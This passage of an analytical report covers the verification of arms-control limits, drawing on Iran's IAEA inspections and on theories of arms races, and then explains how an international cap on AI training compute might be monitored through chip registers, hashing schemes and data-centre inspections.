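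Inspectors could still use satellite pictures, which showed bomb damage and regular traffic at the tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored much of the 60 per cent uranium. After the United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026, inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in June and September. In October Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair the damaged facilities, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because Iran could build a new plant at a different site, and the IAEA does not know exactly where the new plant at Isfahan is.

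In its report of 13 November, quoted in The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, the agency said it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion". This means that the inspectors can't rule out diversion by Iran, not that they have found it. They couldn't rule it out even if the uranium were lying untouched under rubble.

Further pressure on Iran has not reopened the sites to inspectors. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Arab News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). Iran says it cannot accept normal inspections while it is under threat of attack. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany again demanded access to the bombed sites and accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections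 resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

If Iran let the inspectors back in, they could weigh the uranium they found and compare it with the 440.9 kilograms. They would then have to decide whether any missing uranium was buried, destroyed or hidden. They would have no recent total for centrifuges to compare with, because they have not been able to monitor the workshops since 2021.

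## Why arms control is rare, and when displacement defeats it

Governments have never agreed to limit most of the world's weapons. Coe and Vaynman put military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion, about 2.2 per cent of world output, and find this puzzling, since two rivals could make matching cuts, keep the same balance between them and save the money. Since the 1950s scholars have proposed several reasons why such cuts are rare, and some of these also help explain why certain limits restrained so little.

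### Numbers and quality

In his 1958 essay *Arms Races*, the political scientist Samuel Huntington distinguished quantitative races, in which each side builds more of the weapons it already has, from qualitative races, in which each side replaces its weapons with better ones.

Huntington thought races in numbers were more dangerous than races in quality. They cost more every year, and the side that can spend more pulls ahead, so a government may prefer war to continuing the race. A new type of weapon makes the old stocks obsolete and lets the side that was behind start again almost level. Huntington suggested that a race in quality might be a desirable way for the United States and the Soviet Union to compete, at least compared with fighting limited wars.

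His distinction also suggests why a cap on numbers may push rivals towards quality. A navy that can't add an eleventh battleship can still use its budget to improve the ten it has. Quality is also harder to measure, so negotiators often don't limit it. For example, under the 1972 agreement on missile launchers, both countries kept roughly the same number of launchers and put more warheads on their missiles.

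That case fits less well with the idea that races in quality are safe. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy one silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker who fires everything destroys 500 silos and has nothing left. With ten warheads per missile, an attacker can destroy all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles and keep 800 in reserve. The number of missiles is the same, but the incentive to fire first is much stronger. Submarines and bombers limited this danger during the Cold War, because silos held only part of each arsenal.

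### Gray's paradox

Colin Gray, a strategist who advised the Reagan administration, argued in his 1992 book *House of Cards* that arms control must fail between real enemies. As Sibylle Bauer summarizes the paradox, states can get arms control only when they don't need it. States that expect to fight each other won't give up the means of winning, and friendly states have little reason to limit their arms against each other.

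Trachtenberg (2025) applies this to the present in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*. He says the United States neither wants nor needs arms control agreements with Britain or France, while Russia and China are arming to overturn an international order that Washington wants to keep. His institute, the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), adds that governments that expect treaties to improve relations will try to protect the treaties and so be slow to act on violations. The six years of American protests over the Krasnoyarsk radar give this complaint some support.

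Trachtenberg's main historical example is the ABM Treaty. American officials hoped that the Soviet Union would have less reason to build up its missiles if it faced no missile defences, but the largest Soviet build-up of missiles able to destroy American ones came after the treaty was signed in 1972. That hope was clearly wrong, but the treaty's limit on missile defences held for 30 years, and for much of that time the two sides were enemies. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that arms control between enemies must fail.

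Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, reply that states have signed agreements in bad times as well as good. In their view, a state doesn't have to trust its rival, but it must believe the rival sees some benefit in the agreement. Two enemies can both want to save money or avoid an accidental war. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* argues that seeking restraint can itself improve political relations.

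Egel and Vaynman's leading example, the INF Treaty, is a weaker example than it looks because Gorbachev had already begun to change Soviet policy when he signed it. The Limited Test Ban Treaty is a better one, since the superpowers concluded it less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. Gray's supporters could answer that it did little to limit either arsenal. The paradox is difficult to refute because they can always say of any agreement that the parties didn't really need it.

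### Limits as a way of competing

Gray thought rivalry left enemies little worth agreeing on. Maurer, in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, describes rivals who reach agreements in order to compete. He argues that what people want from arms control depends on what they think causes war. Those who blame arms makers and military interests want disarmament, those who blame particular weapons want stability, and those who blame aggressive states want to keep such states weaker than their neighbours. A government with this last aim wants displacement, so it seeks limits where its rival is strong and avoids limits where it leads.

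According to Maurer, the Pentagon's position on the ABM Treaty shifted with what it expected Congress to fund. Melvin Laird, Nixon's defense secretary, and his deputy David Packard believed that the United States was ahead in missile defence and wanted to build 12 sites. In August 1969 funding for the first phase survived a tied Senate vote only because the vice-president broke the tie. Once Laird and Packard saw that Congress might pay for only two sites, they began to favour a strict limit, which would hold the Soviet Union to whatever Congress would allow the United States. When Congress later seemed more generous, the Pentagon asked for four American sites to one Soviet site, but Nixon settled for equal numbers.

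American officials therefore accepted a limit where they thought they were ahead, because they could not use their lead. They also made sure that research could continue and that either country could withdraw. By the late 1990s, many people who shared Laird's view believed the technology was ready, and in December 2001 President Bush announced that the United States would withdraw from the treaty.

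Moving a competition can bring an advantage that doesn't last. The American lead in long-range warheads grew from about 3,200 in 1972 to 4,200 in 1979, but the ratio of American to Soviet warheads fell from 2.3 to 1.8 as Soviet engineers also learned to put multiple warheads on a missile. Critics of the advantage theory argue that agreements mostly record the existing balance. Maurer has much better evidence for Washington than for Moscow because few Soviet documents are available, so it remains uncertain how far Soviet leaders sought advantage in the same way.

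### Too little transparency, or too much

When two rivals fail to agree on a limit that would benefit both, the usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman point out that a state can prove its compliance by giving inspectors enough access, so they ask why states refuse that access.

The model has two states, A and B, in a dispute. B can build new arms, and A watches. In each round, A either fights or offers B a share of what they are disputing. "Fighting" can mean war, sanctions or an arms build-up in response. B decides whether to admit inspectors, accepts or rejects the offer, and then decides whether to pay for an attempt to arm. A is more likely to notice the attempt if B has admitted inspectors. But inspectors may also learn where B's defences are weak or who might join a coup, which would help A in a fight.

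B will not cheat secretly if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds, τ is the chance that A detects a failed attempt, and k is what the attempt costs. S is the total the two states save by not fighting, which A can use to reward B. W is what B would get from a fight once armed, V is what B gets if A catches and punishes it, and δ is how much the next round counts compared with this one. The left side is the reward B risks losing, and the right side is what B can expect to gain.

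Suppose the dispute is worth 10 in total and δ is 0.9. If the two fought now, A would get 6 and B 3.5, and the fight would destroy the other 0.5. Once armed, B would get 8. An attempt to arm costs B 0.5 and succeeds one time in five. Cheating is then worth 0.31 to B, and A has to detect at least 61 per cent of failed attempts to deter it. If A's satellites detect only 30 per cent, there is no deal unless B admits inspectors.

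A second condition protects B from A, since inspectors may learn things that would help A in a fight. Suppose this knowledge would raise A's result in a fight from 6 to 6.1 and lower B's by the same amount. A deal is still possible if inspection detects 66 per cent of failed attempts. If the knowledge raises A's result by 0.2 instead, no deal works, because A cannot offer B enough to keep it from expelling the inspectors and arming, and still do better than by attacking. In general, a deal requires a level of inspection high enough to deter B from cheating and low enough not to tempt A to attack.

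A state that turns inspectors away may therefore have no weapons to hide. In the online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that without a deal, B keeps inspectors out even though A already knows that B will arm. B does so only to avoid giving A an advantage in a fight.

Suppose the two states in the same example keep to the limit but together spend 0.2 on other arms. Their saving falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and even perfect detection no longer deters B, because the reward it would lose is worth only 0.27. Easy displacement can therefore prevent an agreement as well as weaken one.

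### The evidence for the trade-off

Iraq is the clearest case. By 1996 it had suspended its weapons programmes, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein at the time. The CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams and reportedly used visits to contact coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the security service that had hidden the weapons programmes also guarded him. Nearly all the obstructed visits involved such sites, and recordings of his meetings show that he and his officials discussed the danger. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

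Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspection because it had too few weapons. The Admiralty wrote in 1932 that some stocks had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only as long as other countries didn't know. Britain had promised to help France against a German attack, and ministers feared that inspectors would show the French how little help it could give. American officials worried that inspection would reveal the defences of the Philippines to Japan. Limits on armies and air forces, unlike those on battleships, needed inspectors because reservists and civilian aircraft could quickly go to war.

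The superpowers tried to freeze their missile numbers in 1964 and failed, then succeeded in 1972, when satellites were good enough to replace inspectors. Before the INF Treaty, Soviet leaders decided that their army's secrecy hid waste and incompetence more than military strength, which made inspection seem less risky.

The end of New START's inspections also fits the theory. The procedures were the same in 2023 as when Russia accepted them in 2010, but the United States was now helping Ukraine fight Russia. Hostility makes whatever an inspector learns more dangerous, which gives Gray's paradox a mechanism. The theory also accounts for why Iran accepted thorough monitoring at its uranium plants in 2015 but much weaker monitoring at its military bases.

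Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for about 40 per cent of military spending over the past two centuries. This shows how important the cases are, but not how often this trade-off prevented a deal. Governments that dislike a treaty for other reasons can easily say that inspectors would spy.

In the model, a limit of 100 nuclear weapons also needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few secret bombs matter much more when the rival has none. The INF negotiators can still be right that a ban is easier to check, since one extra missile is better proof of a violation under a ban.

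Coe and Vaynman name three things that would ease the trade-off. Better sensors reduce the need for inspectors, and open societies are easier to watch from outside. A third party such as the IAEA can also carry out inspections and report only whether a state is complying, but the CIA's use of the inspection teams in Iraq shows why a state might not trust a third party.

### Which technologies are hardest to limit

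In 2023 Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, asked why the trade-off is mild for some weapons and severe for others. Nearly every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so calling a technology dual-use explains little. They rated technologies as high or low on each of two variables.

*Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses of a technology. It depends on what the equipment looks like, whether military and civilian versions are developed differently, how their owners deploy them, and how fast one can be turned into the other. When the two are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look more closely. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which depends on its range of uses and its cost. Inspecting a widely used technology reveals more information. Inspectors in a drone factory,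 for example, may learn about many products besides the armed drones they came to count.

Vaynman and Volpe applied the ratings to 24 kinds of weapon and weapon platform, which make up 29 episodes because some technologies changed category over time.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | 2 episodes: long-range rockets since 1970, early satellites. Agreements faced few obstacles | 16 episodes, including warships, aircraft and artillery. Most agreements relied on intelligence or on restricted inspections |
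| Hard to tell apart | 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology. Some agreements, several with close inspection | 5 episodes: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, space technology since 1970. Almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner a "dead zone". The only agreement they find there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. They expect AI to fall there too. Daley has extended both this theory and the transparency trade-off to agreements on AI.

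Nuclear plants can serve civilian or military purposes, but they are few and mostly separate from the rest of the economy. In 1967 West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from West German nuclear plants. The officials did not cite any wider military danger from inspection, and they recognized that it would reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

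Space technology moved into the dead zone, where a ban needs inspections that states will not accept. In the 1960s American intelligence was confident it could tell a scientific satellite from an orbiting bomb, and the 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons in orbit needed no inspectors. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also disable it. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American space shuttle, and the Americans refused. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed. American officials thought a ban would need inspectors, but they would not let inspectors near American satellites.

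In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its long-range missiles and its spacecraft, but by the 1970s its missiles were in silos. Vaynman and Volpe think this separation is why the missile limits that failed in 1964 succeeded in 1972, whereas Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Both changes happened at about the same time, so we cannot tell from this case which mattered more.

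The coding has other weaknesses:

- The researchers turned matters of degree into high or low, and when a technology's features pointed in different directions, they had to judge which counted most.
- They rated chemical technology as having few uses because armies have few uses for it. The chemical industry is everywhere, so a rating based on civilian use would have put chemical weapons in the dead zone, along with the convention that sends inspectors to hundreds of plants.
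- They counted the Biological Weapons Convention as support for their theory because it lacks verification, though it is an agreement in a category where they expected none.
- They left out components such as microprocessors, and manufacturing methods. They say that including these would have strengthened their results, since nobody has limited them by treaty, but that states had little reason to try.

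The data also measure only whether states could agree, not whether the agreement restrained them. Warships were easy enough to limit that states signed the Washington treaty, but the signatories still built cruisers.

### When displacement defeats a limit

Displacement does the most damage when a state has a close substitute for what it gave up, can switch to it cheaply, and has years before the parties close the loophole. It defeats a limit meant to hold down a rival's total capability.

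The substitute has to be close because, as in the two-goods model, a poor one never restores what the state has lost.

Switching to a permitted alternative takes time and experience as well as money, and it can be harder for one rival than another. The 1963 test ban moved American nuclear testing underground but slowed the Soviet programme, because the United States had much more practice at testing there.

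How long a gap in a treaty lasts depends on how quickly the parties amend it. If a state needs two years to build a substitute and the parties need eight to limit it, the state can use it freely for six years. The naval powers took eight years to cap cruiser fleets. The state that benefits from the gap must usually consent to the change, and by the time it agrees, it may have finished building. SALT II, for example, mostly froze multiple warheads at levels the two countries had already tested.

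Displacement matters less when a limit has another purpose, such as reducing fallout.

| Limit | Close substitute? | Cheap to switch? | How long the gap stayed open | Was the aim to limit total capability? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1922 | No | Yes, to cruisers | 8 years | Partly | No new American or Japanese battleships for about 15 years |
| Tests in the open air, 1963 | Yes, for most purposes | More so for the United States | 11 years, then a 150-kiloton cap | Some supporters hoped so | Less fallout, little effect on the superpowers' weapons |
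| Missile launchers, 1972 | Yes, more warheads per missile | Yes | 7 years | Largely | Long-range warheads rose by about 60 per cent in the United States and doubled in the Soviet Union |
| Missile defences, 1972 | No | No | The treaty left few gaps | No | Held for 30 years |

The last two rows come closest to a controlled comparison. Nixon and Brezhnev signed both agreements in May 1972, and each side checked them with the same satellites, which were good enough for both. Engineers could get around the missile limits by putting more warheads on each missile, which they already knew how to do, but the ABM Treaty left them no obvious substitute to develop. The comparison is imperfect because missile defences did not yet work well, which made them easier to give up.

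## How a limit on AI training compute would be verified

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be among the hardest technologies to limit, because civilian and military AI look alike and many industries use it. Since 2023 researchers have proposed avoiding this problem by limiting the computation used to train a model. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre, even though they cannot see whether a program running on them is dangerous.

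### Why limit computation

A large AI model consists mainly of billions of numbers, called weights. During *training*, computers run examples through the model, measure its errors and adjust the weights slightly, millions of times. *Inference* means running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Both consist mostly of adding and multiplying numbers with decimal points. Each addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number of FLOPs in a training run is its *training compute*.

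Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out the scheme that many later proposals build on. (Chinchilla was a DeepMind language model.) He observed that models trained with more computation were generally more capable, and that the largest training runs used thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Only large companies and governments could carry out such runs, and they could not easily hide them.

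Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons for regulating computation rather than training data, algorithms or finished models. Outsiders can detect computation because it needs buildings and a lot of electricity. Governments can deny it to others by controlling chip sales. It also comes in countable units. Data and algorithms are information, so anyone who has them can copy them.

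Governments care about what a model can do, and training compute is only a rough proxy for that, since better methods steadily reduce the compute that a given ability requires. But nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Waiting until afterwards is risky because, as Shavit notes, the owner of a finished model can copy its weights unnoticed and run them on ordinary consumer hardware. Inspectors therefore have to catch a forbidden run before it ends or very soon afterwards.

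### The arithmetic of a training run

The usual unit of computing capacity is the *H100-equivalent*, the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip introduced in 2022. An H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. It performs fewer in training because it spends part of its time waiting for data and for other chips. A reasonable estimate of its useful work in training is 400 trillion operations a second, about 40 per cent of the maximum.

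There are 7,776,000 seconds in 90 days, so the number of chips needed to finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in that time is

10²⁶ ÷ (4×10¹⁴ × 7,776,000) ≈ 32,000

Each H100 uses about 700 watts, and its share of the servers, network and cooling brings the total to roughly 1.4 kilowatts. The whole run therefore draws about 45 megawatts, as much as a large town. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 a chip, the chips alone would cost about $1 billion. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs only 320 chips and less than half a megawatt.

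| Run or threshold | FLOP | H100s needed for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | 3×10²³ | 100 | 0.14 MW |
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | 3×10²⁴ | 960 | 1.4 MW |
| European Union threshold | 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
| California threshold | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| Grok 4, 2025 (outside estimate) | 5×10²⁶ | 160,000 | 225 MW |

The leading American companies no longer publish the training compute of their best models, so the figure for xAI's Grok 4 is an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI. Ansari reports that the compute used for leading models has doubled about every six months for 13 years. If that rate continues, the largest training runs at the end of 2026 would use between 3×10²⁷ and 4×10²⁷ FLOP, but outsiders cannot confirm this extrapolation.

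Current laws require developers to report and take precautions above certain compute thresholds, but none caps training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk" and requires its developer to assess the dangers and report serious incidents. In October 2023 President Biden ordered American developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and owners to report very large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's 2025 law on frontier AI also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

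All of these rules rely on developers' own reports. According to Ansari, the European Union, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check a reported figure or detect a training run that a company left out. The naval powers were in a stronger position in the 1920s because an attaché could at least see a rival's battleship.

### Shavit's scheme

Shavit's scheme would let inspectors examine a chip months after a training run and find out what it had been doing. At random moments, the chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, pauses the chip and copies the weights in its memory. The firmware computes a *hash* of the weights, a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint. Changing a single weight would change the hash, and nobody can work out the weights from the hash. The chip stores the hash, and the developer stores the weights.

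The developer also keeps a full record of the run, including the training data in the order it was used, the settings and periodic copies of the whole model. It gives the inspectors hashes of this record, which let them check later that the record hasn't been changed but don't reveal its contents.

Inspectors then choose chips at random. They check each chip's serial number, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. The developer has to produce the record of the run that each hash came from. A country that does not want foreigners in its data centres can send the servers to a neutral site for inspection.

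The inspectors test that record by repeating parts of the training. They start from one saved copy of the model, train it on the data the record lists next, and check whether the result matches the next saved copy. The match is only approximate, because tiny differences in how chips round numbers add up. If the record proves accurate, the inspectors know how much computation the run used and can compare it with the limit.

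Random sampling works well for large runs. Suppose a country has a million H100s and uses 32,000 of them for 90 days of forbidden training, and that each of these stores at least one incriminating hash. Inspectors who check 71 chips have a 90 per cent chance of finding one that was used (1 − 0.968⁷¹). If the forbidden run used only 320 chips, inspectors would have to check about 7,200. By Shavit's own calculation, inspectors can count on catching only runs of at least twice the limit, because a hash stored early in a run could also come from a lawful run that stopped before reaching the limit.

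He also estimated how many inspectors would be needed, assuming a world with 10 million chips three times as fast as the H100. Inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year to catch a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world within a month of its end. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that takes 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

Repeating a whole training run would be expensive, but inspectors could repeat a random sample of it. Suppose the record divides a run into 1,000 stretches and the developer has invented 5 per cent of them. If inspectors repeat 50 stretches chosen at random, they have a 92 per cent chance of including at least one false stretch (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), and they use 5 per cent of the original compute. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the repeats would occupy 1,600 H100s for 90 days. Developers would not hand their data and weights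 to a rival, so Shavit proposed doing the work on a cluster that both sides trust and that is not connected to outside networks. The inspectors would see only the results of agreed tests.

Shavit presented this as a list of research problems, several of them serious. Nobody had proved that developers could not forge a convincing record, and researchers had already fooled early versions of the test. He suggested making developers commit to their settings and data before a run begins, and keeping some of the inspectors' tests secret. Firmware also could not distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. Hundreds of thousands of chips had already been sold, many without the necessary security features.

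### From the factory to the data centre

Inspectors learn little from random checks unless they know which chips exist, so every version of the scheme needs a register of chips. These chips, most of which are commonly called GPUs (graphics processing units), are easier to track than most goods because so few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. China is building its own supply chain, so monitors would need access to Chinese factories as well.

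Monitoring would begin when a factory processes the silicon wafers and continue as other plants cut them up, package the chips with memory, test them and build them into servers. Each chip would receive an identity number, and a register would list its current holder. If chips disappeared on the way, the last recorded holder would have to account for them. The system would resemble New START's record of individual missiles, except that it would cover millions of objects, most of them private property.

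Inspectors would count the chips at the data centre, compare their serial numbers with the register and install cameras to make sure no chips leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that governments could start this immediately. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. They recommend tracking chips rather than searching for data centres, because a secret data centre may be hard to find and the supply of chips passes through a few known places.

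Counting chips on site shows a rival exactly where a country's computing is and how much it has. A chip could instead prove its rough location from a distance by answering a coded message from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The chip signs its replies with a secret key. Scher and Thiergart warn that a government that extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, and that current chips probably could not withstand such an attack.

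### What the declared chips are doing

A registered data centre can run lawful inference or forbidden training on the same chips. A large training run draws high, steady power, so electricity use gives inspectors a first indication. It reveals little else, because climate simulations and other scientific work also draw high, steady power. In April 2026 Ansari found no published study that measured how often power readings alone would raise a false alarm.

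Programs that combine power readings with data on network traffic and chip activity have done better, correctly identifying training 95 per cent of the time across ten kinds of model, though the operators in those tests were not trying to deceive anyone. Even that accuracy would produce many false alarms on a large scale. If 10 of 10,000 computing jobs were forbidden and the program classified both forbidden and permitted jobs correctly 95 per cent of the time, it would flag nine or ten forbidden jobs and about 500 permitted ones. Inspectors would need another method to tell them apart.

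Researchers are now working on finer measurements. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) concerns the electric current that a single chip draws. It refers to a set of recordings from an Nvidia H200 doing training, inference and other work, including some of training hidden inside declared inference. Tests on hidden training are more relevant to a treaty than tests on honest operators.

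Inspectors could also check how the chips are connected. In training, chips constantly exchange large amounts of data, while a model that answers questions in text sends out very little. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and a very slow connection to everything else. Inspectors would have to examine the cables and equipment but would not need to see any code. Ansari doubts that limits on connection speed will stay useful as training methods change. Another option is to build chips that can only do inference. MIRI's *Summary* of the Scher and Thiergart report, from March 2026, notes a growing market for chips specialized in inference, but adds that a determined state might be able to train models on existing inference chips.

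*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) applies Shavit's idea of stored hashes to the cables instead of the chips. Equipment at the edge of a data centre would record a hash and a time for all traffic going in and out. If inspectors later asked about a particular hour, the operator would have to show that its declared work matches the recorded traffic. This could expose undeclared work without inspectors having to trust the chips. They would still have to judge whether the declared work was allowed.

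The least intrusive method would be *attestation*, in which a protected part of the chip signs a statement of what the chip has run. An inspector can check the signature without seeing the code or data. The H100 already has some of the necessary parts, as well as counters that record its operations. But Ansari notes that the counters were designed for finding faults, and that the chip's protected mode did not yet cover jobs spread across many chips, as all large training runs are. He cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure versions, which would take another four years to become common. If the work began in January 2027, secure versions would become common between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about adding a separate secure processor to existing chips, which they think engineers could design and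 test in under two years.

| Step | Is it possible now? | What inspectors learn |
|---|---|---|
| Following chips from the factory | Partly. Trade records exist, a full register does not | Who has how many chips |
| Counting chips on site | Yes | Where the data centres are, their size and layout |
| Checking location remotely | Soon, but not securely against a state | Roughly where each chip is |
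| Reading power meters | Yes, as a rough check | When the chips are busy |
| Classifying work from power and network data | Yes with honest operators, unproven against deception | What kind of work the chips do |
| Slowing outside connections | Probably, with small changes to equipment | How the network is built |
| Re-running samples of work | Needs research and a trusted cluster | Only test results if the cluster is secure, otherwise data, code and weights |
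| Attestation by the chip | Needs years of research and production | Possibly no more than whether the work was allowed |

Ansari rated 20 such methods and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. Scher and Thiergart argue that governments can often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access. That would bring back the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, since an inspector who can walk freely around a data centre may learn things that help a rival. At present, however, a country that keeps inspectors outside its data centres and lets them measure only their electricity use cannot prove much about its compliance.

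### A draft agreement with a ceiling of 10²⁴

MIRI researchers have also written a complete treaty, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They want to stop governments and companies from building AI much more capable than people at every mental task, because they believe such AI could cause human extinction. The treaty's limits are therefore much stricter than any in law.

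| Training compute | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, to modify a model that existed before the agreement | Banned |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed only with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |

By the middle of 2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the draft, people could keep running these models but could not train new ones with that much compute. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low to leave a margin for better training methods, and the draft also restricts research into such methods. Chips can do more operations per second when they use less precise numbers. To prevent developers from using lower precision to get under the ceiling, inspectors would count either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent,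 whichever is higher.

Governments would have to register every group of chips with a combined capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. Chips would count as one group if they were in the same place, were linked by fast connections or were used together on the same task. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Within 120 days each government would submit the location, type, number and connections of its chips. It would then update the list every 90 days and announce transfers 14 days ahead. Broken chips would stay on the list until inspectors certified that they had been destroyed. Companies could keep their chips, but those with small clusters might have to move them to a larger, monitored data centre and use them remotely.

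Scher and colleagues chose 16 based on how long a group of this size would take to train a model. Using 8-bit numbers at half their maximum speed, 16 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. At the slower rate assumed above, reaching 10²⁴ would take five years. Someone with an unregistered group could therefore train a small model without permission but would need years to train a forbidden one.

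A declared data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours. Even daily visits would be too slow to meet the IAEA's standard of timely detection. The draft therefore calls for continuous monitoring on site, and operators would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not verify. A higher ceiling would give inspectors more time, since the same data centre would need 29 days to pass 10²⁶ FLOP.

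Other proposals set the ceiling much higher. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight, four of which ban training above a stated amount of compute. The ceiling is 10²⁴ FLOP in one, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in the other two. The two with the highest ceiling also cap the speed of a cluster, at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations a second, about the peak speeds of 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. A cluster at the higher speed cap, doing useful work 40 per cent of the time, would take more than nine months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. The speed cap therefore gives other governments warning of a breakout, much as New START's limit on spare launchers did.

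Breakout would remain possible under the MIRI draft, because the chips would still exist. A government that expelled the inspectors could start a forbidden run the same day. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and closing the factories, which they think could make breakout take a decade or more. They rejected this because people would lose the benefits of existing AI, and they rely instead on other governments to respond quickly. The draft does allow a cap on yearly chip production.

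The United States and China would form the governing council, and either could veto the technical staff's decisions. Challenge inspections would need the council's approval, whereas under the Chemical Weapons Convention they go ahead unless the council stops them. Military and intelligence data centres could have fewer foreign visitors and more automatic monitoring. Scher and colleagues admit that other members might think this unfair. It would also leave the weakest checks at the sites a rival worries about most.

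### Chips that nobody declared

Suppose the world has 10 million H100-equivalents and inspectors can account for 99 per cent of them. The missing 1 per cent is 100,000 chips, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. As with plutonium at a large reprocessing plant, a small percentage error can be larger than the amount that matters. Some of the missing chips would be broken and others would belong to small firms with poor records, but inspectors could not rule out that all of them were in one secret building.

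The known gap is larger than 1 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which it traced 15.7 million to specific companies. Of the rest, about 1.1 million were in Chinese hands and 3.4 million belonged to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could trace most of these, which would leave about a million untraced. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't show where it is. Epoch AI had located the data centres for only 15 per cent of the chips, although it looked only for large sites and used only public information.

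How much this matters depends on the ceiling. The times in the table again assume that each chip performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The lower power figures use Koopmanschap and Barten's assumption of about one kilowatt per chip.

| H100s at one site | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁶ | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–140 MW | 7 hours | 29 days | A very large site with its own power lines |
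| 10,000 | 10–14 MW | 3 days | 9½ months | Cooling equipment too big for the building |
| 1,000 | 1–1.4 MW | 29 days | 8 years | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1–0.14 MW | 9½ months | 79 years | Ordinary air conditioning |

With a ceiling of 10²⁶ operations, a single site would need about 8,000 chips or more to exceed the limit within a year, and satellites have a fair chance of noticing a site that large. If the ceiling were 10²⁴, 100 chips would be enough, and the site would look from outside like any other small commercial building. Spreading training over several small sites can weaken the registration rule further.

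Satellites can search a country without its government's help. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer built to recognize data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre in his small sample that used more than 10 megawatts and missed all four that used less. Intelligence agencies may well do better. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures, but a government can close its airspace to them.

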